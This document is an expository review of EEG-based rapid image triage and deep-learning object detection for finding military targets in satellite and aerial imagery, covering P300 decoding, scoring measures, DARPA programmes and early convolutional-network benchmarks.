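# Deep learning and brain-signal triage for finding targets in military imagery

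## How brain-signal image triage works and how it is scored

Brain-signal image triage uses a viewer's brain activity to search large collections of pictures. The viewer wears a cap of electrodes and looks for a rare item, such as a missile site, in pictures shown several per second. Software measures the brain's response to each picture and ranks the pictures from strongest response to weakest. An analyst then inspects the top of the list at their own pace. US defence programmes paid for much of the early work in the 2000s, when there was more imagery than trained analysts could search and computers were bad at recognising objects. After 2012, deep neural networks, programs that learn to recognise things from labelled examples, became good at the same task, and military funding moved to them.

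Comparing the two methods takes care because researchers usually score them by different measures, and the brain-signal method does not capture human vision at its best.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. In rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), pictures appear one after another in the same place. EEG triage combines the two with a ranking of the pictures.

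### One chip through the system

An analyst might search a satellite image for surface-to-air missile sites. In *Rapid image analysis using neural signals*, Mathan, Erdogmus and colleagues (2008) worked with images that covered over 200 square kilometres on average, far too much to take in at once. They cut each image into chips, which are tiles of 400 by 400 pixels covering 0.09 square kilometres each. An image of that size yields about 2,200 chips, which take under four minutes to show at ten per second.

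At that rate, each chip stays on the screen for a tenth of a second. In *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*, Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2010) showed chips in blocks of 100, with fewer than five targets per block, at 5 to 10 a second depending on how hard the target was to spot. When the viewer notices a target, such as a missile site, the EEG shows a positive swing in voltage called the P300, strongest towards the back of the head. In *Spatial Filtering Pipeline Evaluation of Cortically Coupled Computer Vision System*, Wang, Healy and colleagues (2019) put it at 300 to 600 milliseconds after the target appears.

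Psychologists knew about the P300 long before anyone used it to sort images. They usually study it with the "oddball" task, in which rare, relevant items appear among frequent, irrelevant ones. According to *Decoding P300 as a shared neural mechanism for oddball target detection*, the most influential explanation is that the brain updates its model of the surroundings when something doesn't match what came before. The review *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* acknowledges that how and why the P300 arises is still unclear. Triage can work without an explanation because it needs only a reliable difference between the response to a noticed target and the response to everything else.

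To find that difference, the system cuts out the second of EEG that follows the chip. With 64 electrodes and about 100 samples from each, this gives 6,400 numbers, which a classifier has to turn into one score. Sajda and colleagues did it in two steps. They divided the second into ten windows of 100 milliseconds. Within window k they multiplied the average voltage x at each electrode i by a weight and added up the results:

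y_k = Σ_i w_ki · x_ki

They chose the weights to make y_k differ as much as possible between targets and non-targets. A second set of weights then combined the windows:

score = Σ_k v_k · y_k

Both sets of weights come from a training run on chips already labeled as containing a target or not. Researchers call the method single-trial decoding because it scores each chip from a single showing.

Triage systems rank the chips by score. In the system from Sajda's group at Columbia University, the analyst got the ranked list inside ordinary image-viewing software, with a toolbar for jumping from one location to the next. In *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2020), people looked for humans in street scenes and, after every 100 pictures, saw the nine with the highest scores.

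A button press alone is an unreliable way to mark targets because reaction times vary, and at ten images a second a press that comes 100 milliseconds late points to the wrong chip. Sajda and colleagues also worried that having to respond would make viewers overanalyse the images and apply too strict a standard for triage. Mathan and colleagues combined button presses with EEG, giving the EEG classifier twice the weight, so their results reflect the combination rather than brain signals alone.

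### Why targets must be rare and decoders need training

The P300 is a response to the unusual, and its size depends on how probable the target is. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* gives around 10% as a share of targets low enough to produce it. Sajda and colleagues warn that viewers lose focus and miss things if targets are either too scarce or too common, so in one test they mixed 40 candidate chips from a computer vision program with 760 distractors. People are also briefly prone to miss a second target just after noticing one (the "attentional blink"), and Zheng and colleagues kept their targets at least half a second apart. Analysts with a new satellite image cannot fully control the proportion and spacing of targets as experimenters can, because they don't know where the targets are.

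Mathan and colleagues estimate that these responses measure about 1 to 10 microvolts, against background activity of 10 to 100 microvolts, and an eye blink can hide them completely. To reduce the noise, laboratories usually repeat the same stimulus and average the recordings. But random noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 showings. At ten showings a second, that is ten seconds per chip, long enough for the viewer to examine it properly. Single-trial decoders instead combine information across electrodes.

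Wang and colleagues list further difficulties. Because targets are rare, the classifier has few positive examples to learn from. The brain responses also overlap, since three to six more pictures appear before the P300 arrives, and each produces its own response. Showing pictures faster can also weaken the signal. In *Target-Related Alpha Attenuation in a Brain-Computer Interface Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Calibration*, the P300 difference between targets and non-targets at one electrode fell from 5.5 to 3.5 when the rate rose from one picture a second to four, and triage systems commonly run faster than that.

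Brain signals also vary from person to person, and from day to day in the same person. *Decoding P300 Variability Using Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the size and timing of the P300 change with mental workload and with how closely the target resembles the background. This is why each viewer traditionally completes a calibration session. Sajda and colleagues used 25 to 35 blocks of known chips, which take 4 to 12 minutes to view, not counting breaks.

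Even after calibration, accuracy varies between viewers. In *The Analytic Bilinear Discrimination of Single-Trial EEG Signals in Rapid Image Triage*, Yu, Al-Nashash and colleagues (2014) trained a separate classifier for each of 22 people, who searched aerial images with about 72 targets among more than 4,400 non-targets. Balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%, ranged from 71% to 96% across viewers.

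Decoders need less calibration than they used to. In *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that several decoders now do about as well on new viewers as on familiar ones, provided the type of target stays the same. In a harder test with 71 people, they trained decoders on people who looked for one type of target, such as cars in drone pictures, and tested them on others who looked for a different type, such as planes in satellite pictures. Their own EEG-only decoder averaged between 75% and 85% balanced accuracy. Sajda and colleagues had expected the content of the training pictures to matter little, because the decoder detects the viewer's interest rather than the object. Li and colleagues found that average brain responses differed between search tasks. This is evidence against that expectation,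 but not decisive evidence, because different people did each task.

In the related task of identifying which of 200 pictures a person was looking at, decoders can still do much worse on viewers they were not trained on. As of November 2026, according to *GALA* (2026), the best decoders ranked the right picture first more than 80% of the time for a viewer they had trained on, but only 20 to 30% of the time for a new viewer. The *GALA* method raised the figure for new viewers to 79% by adapting to their unlabelled recordings. Some of that gain comes from the test's one-to-one pairing of recordings and pictures, since a matching procedure that adapts using only this pairing reaches about 63%. Triage has no such pairing, because the chip on screen is already known and the system must determine whether it held a target.

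### The measures

Whether the scores come from brain signals or a vision model, someone has to choose a threshold above which a chip is flagged. The hit rate is the share of target chips that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of empty chips that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Plain accuracy, the share of all chips sorted correctly, is nearly useless here. If 90% of the images are empty, a program that flags nothing is 90% accurate and finds no targets at all. Balanced accuracy repairs this by giving the two classes equal weight:

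balanced accuracy = ½ × (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate)

The program that flags nothing now gets 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Both of these depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The curve plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. Meng, Meriño and colleagues (2012), in *Characterization and Robust Classification of EEG Signal from Image RSVP Events*, interpret the AUC more usefully as the probability that a randomly chosen target ranks above a randomly chosen non-target. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Their decoder, which was built to detect airplanes in bursts of 12 pictures a second, reached 0.89 within a session and 0.84 across viewers. Zheng and colleagues chose the AUC because it suits data in which one class is much larger than the other. But it summarises the whole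 curve, including thresholds too lax for any analyst to use, and it leaves out how many of the flagged chips are real targets.

Object detectors are vision models that draw boxes around objects, name them and attach a confidence to each. Evaluators score them with another measure, average precision. They count a box as correct only if it overlaps closely enough with a box that a person drew. They then go through the boxes from most to least confident, noting at each step the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall.

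A detector's average precision of 0.6 cannot be compared directly with an EEG decoder's AUC of 0.9. A chip with five aircraft in it counts as one item for the decoder and five for the detector, and the detector is also penalized for misplacing a box, while the decoder never has to give a location. The detector has no ordinary false-alarm rate, because an image has no fixed number of empty boxes to divide by. The chance level for AUC is 0.5 however rare the targets are, but for average precision it is roughly the share of targets among the items, which may be one in a thousand. For a fair comparison, the experimenter has to reduce the detector's output to one number per chip, such as its highest confidence anywhere in the chip, and compute the AUC on the same chips that the viewer saw.

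### A worked example

Suppose a collection has 100,000 chips, of which 100 contain a target. Showing them all at ten per second takes about 2.8 hours. Suppose also that the decoder has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, which gives a balanced accuracy of 85%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with a target | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Empty chips | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
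| All chips | 10,070 | 89,930 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,070 flagged chips (under 1%) are real targets, but the analyst now has to inspect only a tenth of the collection to find four fifths of the targets in it. The plain accuracy is 90%, while a program that flagged nothing would score 99.9%.

Time savings need to be measured as carefully as accuracy. If an analyst spends one second on each chip, the whole collection takes 27.8 hours. Triage takes 2.8 hours of flashing and another 2.8 of checking, so it is about five times faster rather than ten, before counting breaks or calibration. Published speeds do not always include the checking. Mathan and colleagues report that their viewers covered 0.86 square kilometres a second. Six of the seven viewers saw ten chips a second, or 0.9 square kilometres a second, and the seventh saw them at two thirds of that speed. Those display rates average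 0.86, so the reported figure seems to leave out rests and the inspection of flagged places.

The example may also overstate how well the viewer would perform, because attention and the P300 could weaken over 100 seconds of empty terrain between targets. It has one target per thousand chips, compared with about 16 for Yu and colleagues and about 40 for Li and colleagues.

The same arithmetic applies to a neural network. With a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, it would flag the same 10,070 chips, though no person would have to view the full set first. For half of its flags to be real at that hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0008, less than a hundredth of the rate in the example. With targets this rare, progress depends far more on lowering the false-alarm rate than on raising the hit rate.

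### Careful looking, the glance and the decoded glance

Comparisons between people and machines often conflate what a person can see with time to look, what the same person sees in a tenth of a second, and what a decoder recovers of that glance from scalp EEG. The second is less than the first, and the third is generally less than the second. A vision model that outscores an EEG decoder has therefore not necessarily outperformed the viewer.

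Analysts can miss targets even when they have unlimited time, so it would be a mistake to treat their judgments as ground truth. In the study by Mathan and colleagues, the seven military analysts searched with ordinary mapping software for as long as they liked and found 87% of the missile sites on average. With triage they found 96%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a target counted as found in the triage condition if a highlighted area on the map overlapped it.

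People can take in a surprising amount at a glance. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* reviews the psychologist Mary Potter's classic experiments, in which people told what scene to look for detected it better than chance at 113 milliseconds a picture. A later study lowered the time to under 80 milliseconds. Better than chance is a low standard, though, and Sajda and colleagues note that after 50 milliseconds a viewer may know that there was a car but not what model. The eyes also have no time to move, so a viewer can miss a small target near the edge of a chip that anyone would find in two seconds.

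*The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* (Marathe, Ries and colleagues, 2015) measured both what viewers noticed, from their button presses, and how much of it a decoder could recover from their EEG. At the US Army Research Laboratory, 17 people watched scenes of a simulated desert town at two per second and pressed a button whenever they saw a person with a weapon. When the stream contained only armed people and empty streets, the decoder had an AUC above 0.97 and error rates under 10% for both.

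Then the experimenters added people without weapons. The viewers' error rate on targets more than doubled and their median reaction time rose from 515 to 603 milliseconds, but they could still tell armed from unarmed people well. The decoder wrongly classed 39% of the unarmed people as targets. This may be because the early part of the P300 was similar for anything rare, armed or not, and only the later part differed between the two. A decoder that has learned to detect surprise will also flag many surprising things that aren't targets.

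Marathe and colleagues tried to reduce the decoder's errors by sending its least confident decisions back to a person, whom they simulated as always right. Relabelling the least confident fifth cut errors on targets by 36%. But among the decisions left to the decoder, the error rate on unarmed people remained high at every level of confidence.

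## Before 2012: why analysts' brains were used to sort images

The people who built EEG triage systems in the 2000s believed that computers recognised objects badly, that people recognised them quickly and well, and that there were too few trained analysts. Mathan, Ververs and colleagues wrote in *Neurotechnology for Image Analysis* that imagery had become cheap to collect and store, but analysts searched it slowly and most intelligence imagery went unexamined. Computer vision could screen some images, but in many settings it missed more targets than a person, raised more false alarms and coped worse with unfamiliar examples.

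The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, paid for much of this work on the same reasoning. Kruse, the agency's programme manager, wrote in a set of slides, *Operational Neuroscience* (2008), that human detection rates could be well above 99% and that machine vision had not matched human sensitivity or flexibility. Her slides also contain evidence that viewers needed to look longer at less typical targets. In three examples they needed about 35, 126 and 199 milliseconds, but a system that shows ten chips a second allows only 100 milliseconds for each.

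Flexibility was the stronger part of the argument. An EEG decoder can flag any target the viewer notices, without the description or examples that a machine detector needs. In MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life*, Paul Sajda, who led the Columbia group, said he designed his system to find things analysts think are "unusual" as well as specific targets. As late as 2010, Sajda and colleagues thought general-purpose computer vision was "many years, if not decades, away".

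### How machines found objects

For most object detectors before 2012, a programmer chose what to measure in a picture, such as edges, corners or texture, and a separate classifier learned which measurements indicated the target. Template matching, a simpler method, slid a stored picture of the target across the image and looked for a close match.

The aerial detector that Sajda and colleagues used took a lot of human preparation. Its designers wrote rules in formal logic that described each kind of object as a set of parts. An airfield consisted of buildings and straight lines (the airstrips), and a building consisted of more lines. The program found lines and shapes in the image and calculated how well they fitted the rules, scoring separately how true a statement seemed and how much evidence there was for it. A separate classifier sorted patches of ground about 200 metres across by texture,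 into types such as forest or desert, so that the program could skip unlikely places.

Kapoor, Shenoy and Tan (2008), in *Combining Brain Computer Interfaces with Vision for Object Categorization*, used a method that needed no rules about particular objects. Their program picked out distinctive points in a picture and summarised the pattern around each one as a list of numbers, called a SIFT descriptor. To compare two pictures, it sorted their descriptors into bins, first small and then progressively larger, and counted how many descriptors from one picture fell into the same bins as descriptors from the other. The similarity of the two pictures was

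K = Σ_i w_i · N_i

where N_i is the number of new matches at bin size i, and the weight w_i is smaller for larger bins because a match there is looser. A classifier then learned the categories from these similarities.

Descriptors of this kind tolerate moderate changes in position, rotation and lighting, and can still match an object that is partly hidden. Larger changes caused trouble because an object seen from another side or in long shadow has different edges and corners. Cluttered backgrounds were also a problem because they contain many edges and corners that resemble the target's. Sajda and colleagues wrote that people recognise objects despite extreme changes in scale, lighting and pose, whereas machine vision had succeeded mostly on highly constrained problems.

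### Tests against manual search

Researchers first had to show that they could sort pictures by EEG quickly enough to be useful. In *Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search* (Gerson, Parra and Sajda, 2006), a classifier read the viewer's EEG in real time and used it to reorder the pictures. *Optimising the Number of Channels in EEG-Augmented Image Search* (Healy and Smeaton) calls this the seminal work in the field and describes its targets as pictures of a person in a forest. A human figure is a familiar shape, so this was probably an easier test than most satellite searches.

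Bigdely-Shamlo, Vankov and colleagues (2008), at the University of California, San Diego, made the task more like an analyst's. According to NITRC's description of the recordings, *EEG Study data of Rapid Serial Visual Presentation (RSVP) in ESS format*, people watched satellite pictures of London at 12 a second in bursts of 4.1 seconds, or about 49 pictures. They looked for a small aeroplane and, after each burst, pressed one of two buttons to say whether they had seen it. That answer applied to the whole burst, so only the EEG could indicate which picture held the plane.

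Mathan and colleagues measured how much time triage saved over ordinary searching, which neither design above did. They used a satellite image of a peninsula, divided into 783 chips. The five targets were three golf courses, an oil storage depot and an oil tanker. Seventeen engineers and scientists at Honeywell searched the whole image with mapping software, while six graduate students viewed the chips in rapid succession. Five of the students saw each chip for 75 milliseconds, so a full sweep took 58 seconds. The manual searchers took 7.2 minutes on average to find four of the five targets, and the students took 1.33 minutes.

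The comparison behind this fivefold saving has several weaknesses. Different people did the two tasks. Each student swept the same image at several speeds, and the comparison uses only the fastest available, so some students may already have seen the targets at a slower speed. The 1.33 minutes also excludes the time spent training the decoder and inspecting the places it flagged. On the other hand, the manual searchers knew the number of targets and could stop after finding the last one, which made their times shorter than an analyst's would be.

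In their later missile-site study, Mathan and colleagues had the same analysts search with triage and by hand. The analysts covered 0.15 square kilometres a second by hand, and the reported speed with triage was nearly six times that. They averaged 3.9 false positives with triage and 0.8 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of seven people could easily miss a real one.

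Viewers in the peninsula experiment had particular trouble with a golf course that lay where four chips met and with the oil tanker, which was small and away from the centre of its chip. Mathan and colleagues suggest overlapping the chips, which would help but would also give the viewer more pictures to watch. Kruse's slides show another remedy, in which a simple vision program found objects that shared features with the target and shifted the chips to centre them. Systems designed around human vision therefore worked better when some machine vision was applied first.

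### Three ways to combine the machine and the viewer

Sajda and colleagues described three arrangements: the computer goes first, the viewer goes first, or both score the same pictures and a program merges the scores. They tested the first two.

When the computer goes first, the vision program flags many possible targets, and the viewer's EEG is used to filter out false positives. Sajda and colleagues tried this on missile sites, which suit a rule-based detector because the launchers stand in a radial pattern with paths between them. The detector selected its 40 best candidates from an image of about 450 million pixels. Five people then viewed these image chips, mixed with 760 distractors, at five chips a second. Ranking by EEG cut the false positives among the 40 by about half without losing a missile site. With the combined system, people also found targets about four times as fast as by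 manual search, with fewer false alarms.

The halving depends on a threshold that the experimenters set knowing which candidates were real, but an analyst would not know this. The fourfold gain is measured against unaided search of the entire image, so it includes the vision program's contribution. Showing 800 chips at five a second takes 160 seconds, enough time for an analyst without EEG to look directly at each of the 40 candidates for four seconds. The experiment did not test this, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from brain signals.

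When nobody can tell the computer what to look for, a person first views a sample of the images, and those that evoke the strongest EEG responses become training examples for the vision program. Sajda and colleagues tested this method on a search for helipads, showing chips (small sections cut from a larger image) at ten a second. Their program linked chips that looked alike in a network. It then spread the EEG labels along the links, so that a chip similar to several probable helipads moved up the ranking. Because EEG labels are often wrong, the program also reversed the labels that disagreed most with those of similar-looking chips.

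Of the 20 chips that ranked highest by EEG alone, 45% were false positives, compared with 15% after the vision program had spread and corrected the labels. Elsewhere, the paper gives the error rate of EEG alone in the top 20 as about 65%. The experimenters had centred each helipad in its chip, which can't be done with a new image whose helipads haven't been found. They had also told the viewers what to look for, so the experiment did not test a search for unspecified targets. In *Closing the loop in cortically-coupled computer vision* (2011), Pohlmeyer, Wang and colleagues later alternated the two steps, using the viewer's responses to rank pictures by visual similarity and then repeating the process.

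Kapoor and colleagues tested the remaining arrangement, in which the computer and the brain both contribute to a single decision. They used recordings of 14 people looking at faces, animals and inanimate objects. The participants were counting butterflies, which kept them attentive, and were not trying to sort the pictures. In earlier work on these recordings, Shenoy and Tan had identified the category correctly 55.3% of the time from one showing and 73.5% of the time with up to ten showings. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

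To add computer vision, Kapoor and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of pictures was according to the SIFT features, and how similar the EEG responses of each viewer were to the same pair. They then added up these similarities with a weight for each source:

K = α_0 · K_vision + α_1 · K_viewer 1 + … + α_k · K_viewer k

They chose non-negative weights that brought K as close as possible to an ideal table with a 1 for every pair from the same category and a 0 for every other pair. Classification using the combined similarities was significantly more accurate than classification using vision or EEG alone.

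Kapoor and colleagues concluded that EEG contained useful information that the vision methods of the time did not capture. Their experiment is better evidence for combining EEG with computer vision than a comparison with manual search, because they tested each source separately on the same pictures. But the combination could use several people's responses to one picture, which takes a lot of labor. Faces also produce a distinctive dip in the EEG about 170 milliseconds after they appear, which would not help an analyst looking for fuel tanks. And EEG might add less to a better vision program than it did to SIFT features, because the better program might already capture some of the same information.

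### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA's programme for image analysts, Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts, aimed to raise their throughput by 300%. Kruse reported first-phase improvements of 555% to 1,696% for three approaches. In one example, a trained analyst would have needed an estimated 135 minutes to search 315 square kilometres for helipads by hand. Viewing the same area cut into 3,300 chips took about 10 minutes, including breaks. The other programme, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS), was for soldiers who would otherwise scan the terrain with binoculars. A 120-megapixel camera on a tripod filmed a 120-degree view, algorithms picked out possible threats, and a soldier in an EEG cap viewed the selected images at about ten a second.

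DARPA's release on CT2WS, reprinted as *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), reports 810 false alarms an hour for the camera and algorithms without a person. When a person in an EEG cap reviewed the images, false alarms fell to 5 an hour, and the system recognised 91% of targets without radar. With a commercial radar added, detection reached 100%.

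The baseline of 810 came from the kit's own algorithms, which HRL Laboratories had developed. Microwave Journal's *HRL to Continue Work on Bio-inspired Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System* describes them as part of a "bio-inspired" design. The baseline was so high because, according to Kruse's 2008 slides, the algorithms were meant to have high detection rates and high false-alarm rates, and the EEG would help remove the false alarms. A detector meant to work alone would have used a stricter threshold. The release does not give the algorithms' own detection rate, without which no one can work out how many false alarms they would have raised at 91%.

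Two other details make the result harder to interpret. The release mentions 2,304 "target events" an hour without defining the term. If they were all real targets, one appeared every 1.6 seconds, far more often than a soldier on watch would expect. Kruse's slides also set a goal of at least 98% detection, which the kit did not meet without radar.

Even if the fall from 810 to 5 is accurate, it measures the combined benefit of adding a person and a cap. DARPA reported no test in which someone watched the same images without a cap and pressed a button to mark targets.

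### Did EEG add anything to a button press?

A button costs far less than an EEG system, needs no gel or calibration, and gives a clear answer. Researchers preferred EEG for two reasons. The first was speed. According to Kruse's slides, the brain detects a target at about 200 milliseconds, and the button press comes at about 550. This head start matters little in triage, because the analyst inspects the ranked list only after the pictures have gone by. The second and better reason is that a button press doesn't show which chip in a fast stream the analyst reacted to.

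A system could allow for the imprecise timing of button presses by marking every chip that might have caused the press. Marathe and colleagues counted a press as a response to a picture if it came 200 to 1,000 milliseconds later, an interval that covers eight chips at ten chips a second. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, an EEG decoder found 80 targets by flagging 10,070 chips. A viewer who pressed for the same 80 targets would mark 640 chips, plus eight for every mistaken press. The button's list would be as long as the decoder's only if the viewer pressed by mistake about 1,200 times, or once every eight or nine seconds. This comparison assumes that people press for every target their brain responds to, which Sajda and colleagues doubted because they expected viewers to be too strict. Still, imprecise timing alone is a weak argument against the button.

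The studies that reported the largest time savings do not show how much the EEG contributed, because they combined it with key presses. In the peninsula experiment, Mathan and colleagues put a hotspot on the map only very close to a key press, so the EEG could refine the location of a target the viewer had reported but could not add one the viewer had missed. For the missile-site study, they published only the combined result. They acknowledged that key presses alone can give accurate triage and that, for some people, key presses work better than EEG.

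When Marathe and colleagues added unarmed people to their scenes, the accuracy of viewers' button presses fell less than the decoder's. The viewers' median d′ fell from 4.25 to 3.49, which is still very good. This measure is 0 for guessing and rises as people get better at telling targets from everything else. The pictures appeared at only two a second, though, which made it easy to match each press to its picture. The experiment shows that people's deliberate judgments can be more selective than their decoded EEG, but it doesn't test the fast streams for which researchers wanted EEG.

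The case for using EEG would be much stronger if it revealed targets that viewers did not know they had seen. DARPA's release suggested that it could, saying that the brain detects movement a person may not be aware of. But Sajda and colleagues, whose work DARPA funded, wrote that they had no evidence of unconscious detection in their signals.

*Through A Scanner Quickly*, by Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues, describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, with 12 professional airport baggage screeners. The screeners watched 100 bursts of 50 X-ray image chips, shown at ten a second, and pressed a button after each burst to say whether it had contained a threat. Sixty of the bursts did. The threats included two kinds of weapon, one with a standard appearance and one whose appearance varied.

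| | Bags seen from above | Bags seen from the side |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a threat when the standard weapon was there | 98% | 65% |
| Reported a threat when the variable weapon was there | 39% | 32% |
| Reported a threat when there was none | 25% | 28% |

For the variable weapon, the screeners did little better than guess. The standard weapon produced a clear P300 in their EEG, but the response to a bag containing the variable weapon did not differ measurably from the response to the same bag without it. The brain signal was therefore absent for the targets that screeners had trouble reporting with the button. Trumbo and colleagues averaged the EEG over many bursts and did not build a single-trial decoder, so they could have missed occasional responses to weapons that the screeners failed to report. Still, the result weakens the claim that EEG triage works for anything a person might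 look for, because professionals could not reliably find an object of variable appearance at this speed, even in bags that the Transportation Security Administration had rated as easy.

Trumbo and colleagues also describe two studies from 2011 that seem to conflict. Dias and Parra found a distinct EEG response only when viewers were aware that a burst of images contained a target, which suggests that the recording adds little to what people can report. Healy and Smeaton found that four channels of EEG raised the accuracy of image classification by nearly 50% over button presses alone. Both findings can be right, because a viewer may know that a target went by without being able to say which of 50 pictures it was in. EEG can help to find that picture even if it never detects a target the viewer missed. Trumbo and colleagues also cite a mammography study in support of EEG, but its gain came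 from using several electrodes instead of one, so it doesn't show that EEG improves on button presses.

Recordings from DARPA's programme could have tested part of this. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* (Waytowich, Lawhern and colleagues, 2016) describes CT2WS laboratory sessions in which 15 people, each wearing 64 electrodes, watched half-second clips and pressed a button for each target. A tenth of the clips contained a target, either a person or a vehicle. Because the sessions recorded both EEG and button presses, researchers could check whether the EEG revealed any targets for which nobody pressed the button.

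## 2012 to 2018: convolutional networks learn to search aerial and satellite images

In 2012, the year DARPA published its CT2WS results, a convolutional network won the best-known contest in image recognition by a wide margin. A convolutional network learns small visual filters from labelled pictures and applies them across a whole image. In 2017, researchers used one to search a large part of China for surface-to-air missile sites, which Sajda's and Mathan's groups had both used as targets to test EEG triage.

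### From pixels to a decision

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. For a filter w and a picture x, the output at row r and column c is

y(r, c) = max(0, b + Σ_i Σ_j w(i, j) · x(r + i, c + j))

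Here i and j index the rows and columns of the filter, b is a constant that the network also learns, and the maximum turns negative results into zero.

Suppose each of the filter's three rows has the weights −1, 0 and 1, and b is zero. Over evenly lit ground, the output is zero. Over a boundary with a brightness of 20 on the left and 200 on the right, the output is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. This filter detects vertical edges that are darker on the left. The network applies the same nine weights everywhere, so it can detect such an edge anywhere in the picture without learning separate weights for each position.

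Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Many networks then shrink the maps by pooling, commonly by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. Pooling makes the result less sensitive to small shifts but loses fine detail. The next layer applies new filters to all of these maps together, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and arcs. Later layers combine those into larger patterns, such as a ring of launch pads.

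The final layer gives each category k a score s_k and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

At first the weights are random and so are the answers. Training consists of showing the network labelled pictures and measuring its error, usually as L = −log(p of the correct category). This is about 0.1 if the network gave the correct category a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Working backwards from the last layer, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

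w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and it repeats over many batches of pictures.

A convolutional network learns its filters from training examples, whereas earlier detectors measured features that a programmer had chosen. This removed much of the weakness in automatic detection that EEG triage was built to work around, because nobody had to specify how a missile site looks in shadow, in forest or half built. The networks still needed labelled examples, so EEG triage kept its advantage for targets with few or none, at least until the 2020s, when vision models appeared that needed no training on the specific category.

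### ImageNet and the human estimate

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with five layers of filters and 60 million weights, trained on more than a million photographs. A version of it won the 2012 contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features.

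By early 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft had reduced the error to 4.94%, as they reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Later that year the same group won the contest with 3.57%, using a much deeper design called ResNet. Both results beat the usual estimate of human error, 5.1%.

That estimate comes from one annotator, whose test Russakovsky and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015). The annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images, spending about a minute on each and choosing from the 1,000 categories with example pictures on screen. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of 258 test images wrong. Many of the annotators' mistakes came from not knowing the categories well, since they include more than 100 dog breeds.

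The 5.1% therefore reflects careful looking and knowledge of an unusual list, not what people see at a glance, and it has little bearing on satellite search. People usually take photographs from the ground, with the subject upright and fairly large, and every contest image contained something from the list. An analyst looking for missile sites has only one category to learn but must search a vast area, nearly all of it empty.

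### Why views from above were harder

*DOTA* (Xia, Bai and colleagues, 2017) described the difficulties of detecting objects in aerial images and introduced a collection of 2,806 aerial and satellite images with 188,282 labelled objects in 15 categories. Of these objects, 57% were only 10 to 50 pixels high, compared with 14% in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of ordinary photographs. Small objects lose the most detail when a network reduces an image's resolution. ResNet halves the resolution five times, so an object 10 pixels wide spans only about a third of the width of one position on the final map.

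Objects seen from above can also point in any direction, whereas cars in an ordinary photograph are nearly always the right way up, and a learned filter does not automatically recognise a rotated pattern. An upright box around a diagonally moored ship also includes much of the neighbouring ships. Xia and colleagues therefore had experts mark the four corners of each object, so that the boxes could tilt. They adapted a standard detector to predict tilted boxes, and it scored 54.1% in mean average precision (average precision averaged over the categories). The same detector trained on upright boxes scored 40.0% against the tilted labels.

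Their images measured up to about 4,000 by 4,000 pixels, too large for the detectors to process whole. Xia and colleagues cut them into tiles of 1,024 pixels that overlapped by half, ran the detector on each tile, and then merged the results and removed duplicate boxes. Mathan and colleagues had suggested overlapping chips for EEG triage, but there the extra chips take up a viewer's time rather than computing time.

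The shortage of labels was harder to fix. Most earlier overhead collections had a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of labeled objects, often only vehicles or ships. One remedy was pretraining. A network first learns its filters from ImageNet photographs, then adjusts them on a smaller set of overhead images. This works because edges, corners and textures are useful for recognizing objects in both kinds of image. Pretraining was still standard in 2026, when Cai, Li and colleagues used ImageNet to pretrain every network they compared in *PKINet-v2*.

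The other remedy was to label more images. For *xView*, Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) labelled about a million objects in 60 categories, across 1,400 square kilometres of satellite imagery with 0.3-metre pixels. Several of them worked for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental or for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government. Their project came soon after the Pentagon launched Project Maven, its automatic detection programme.

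Lam and colleagues trained the same detector three ways and reported mean average precision of 14.6%, 15.5% and 25.9%, the highest coming from training on tiles of several sizes. On construction sites, the detector scored under 2% when trained only on small tiles, probably because the tile edges cut the sites into pieces, and 17% when trained on mixed sizes. The best version reached 67% on passenger and cargo planes, which are large and usually stand on plain runways, but less than 1% on pickup trucks, despite having more than a thousand labelled examples of them.

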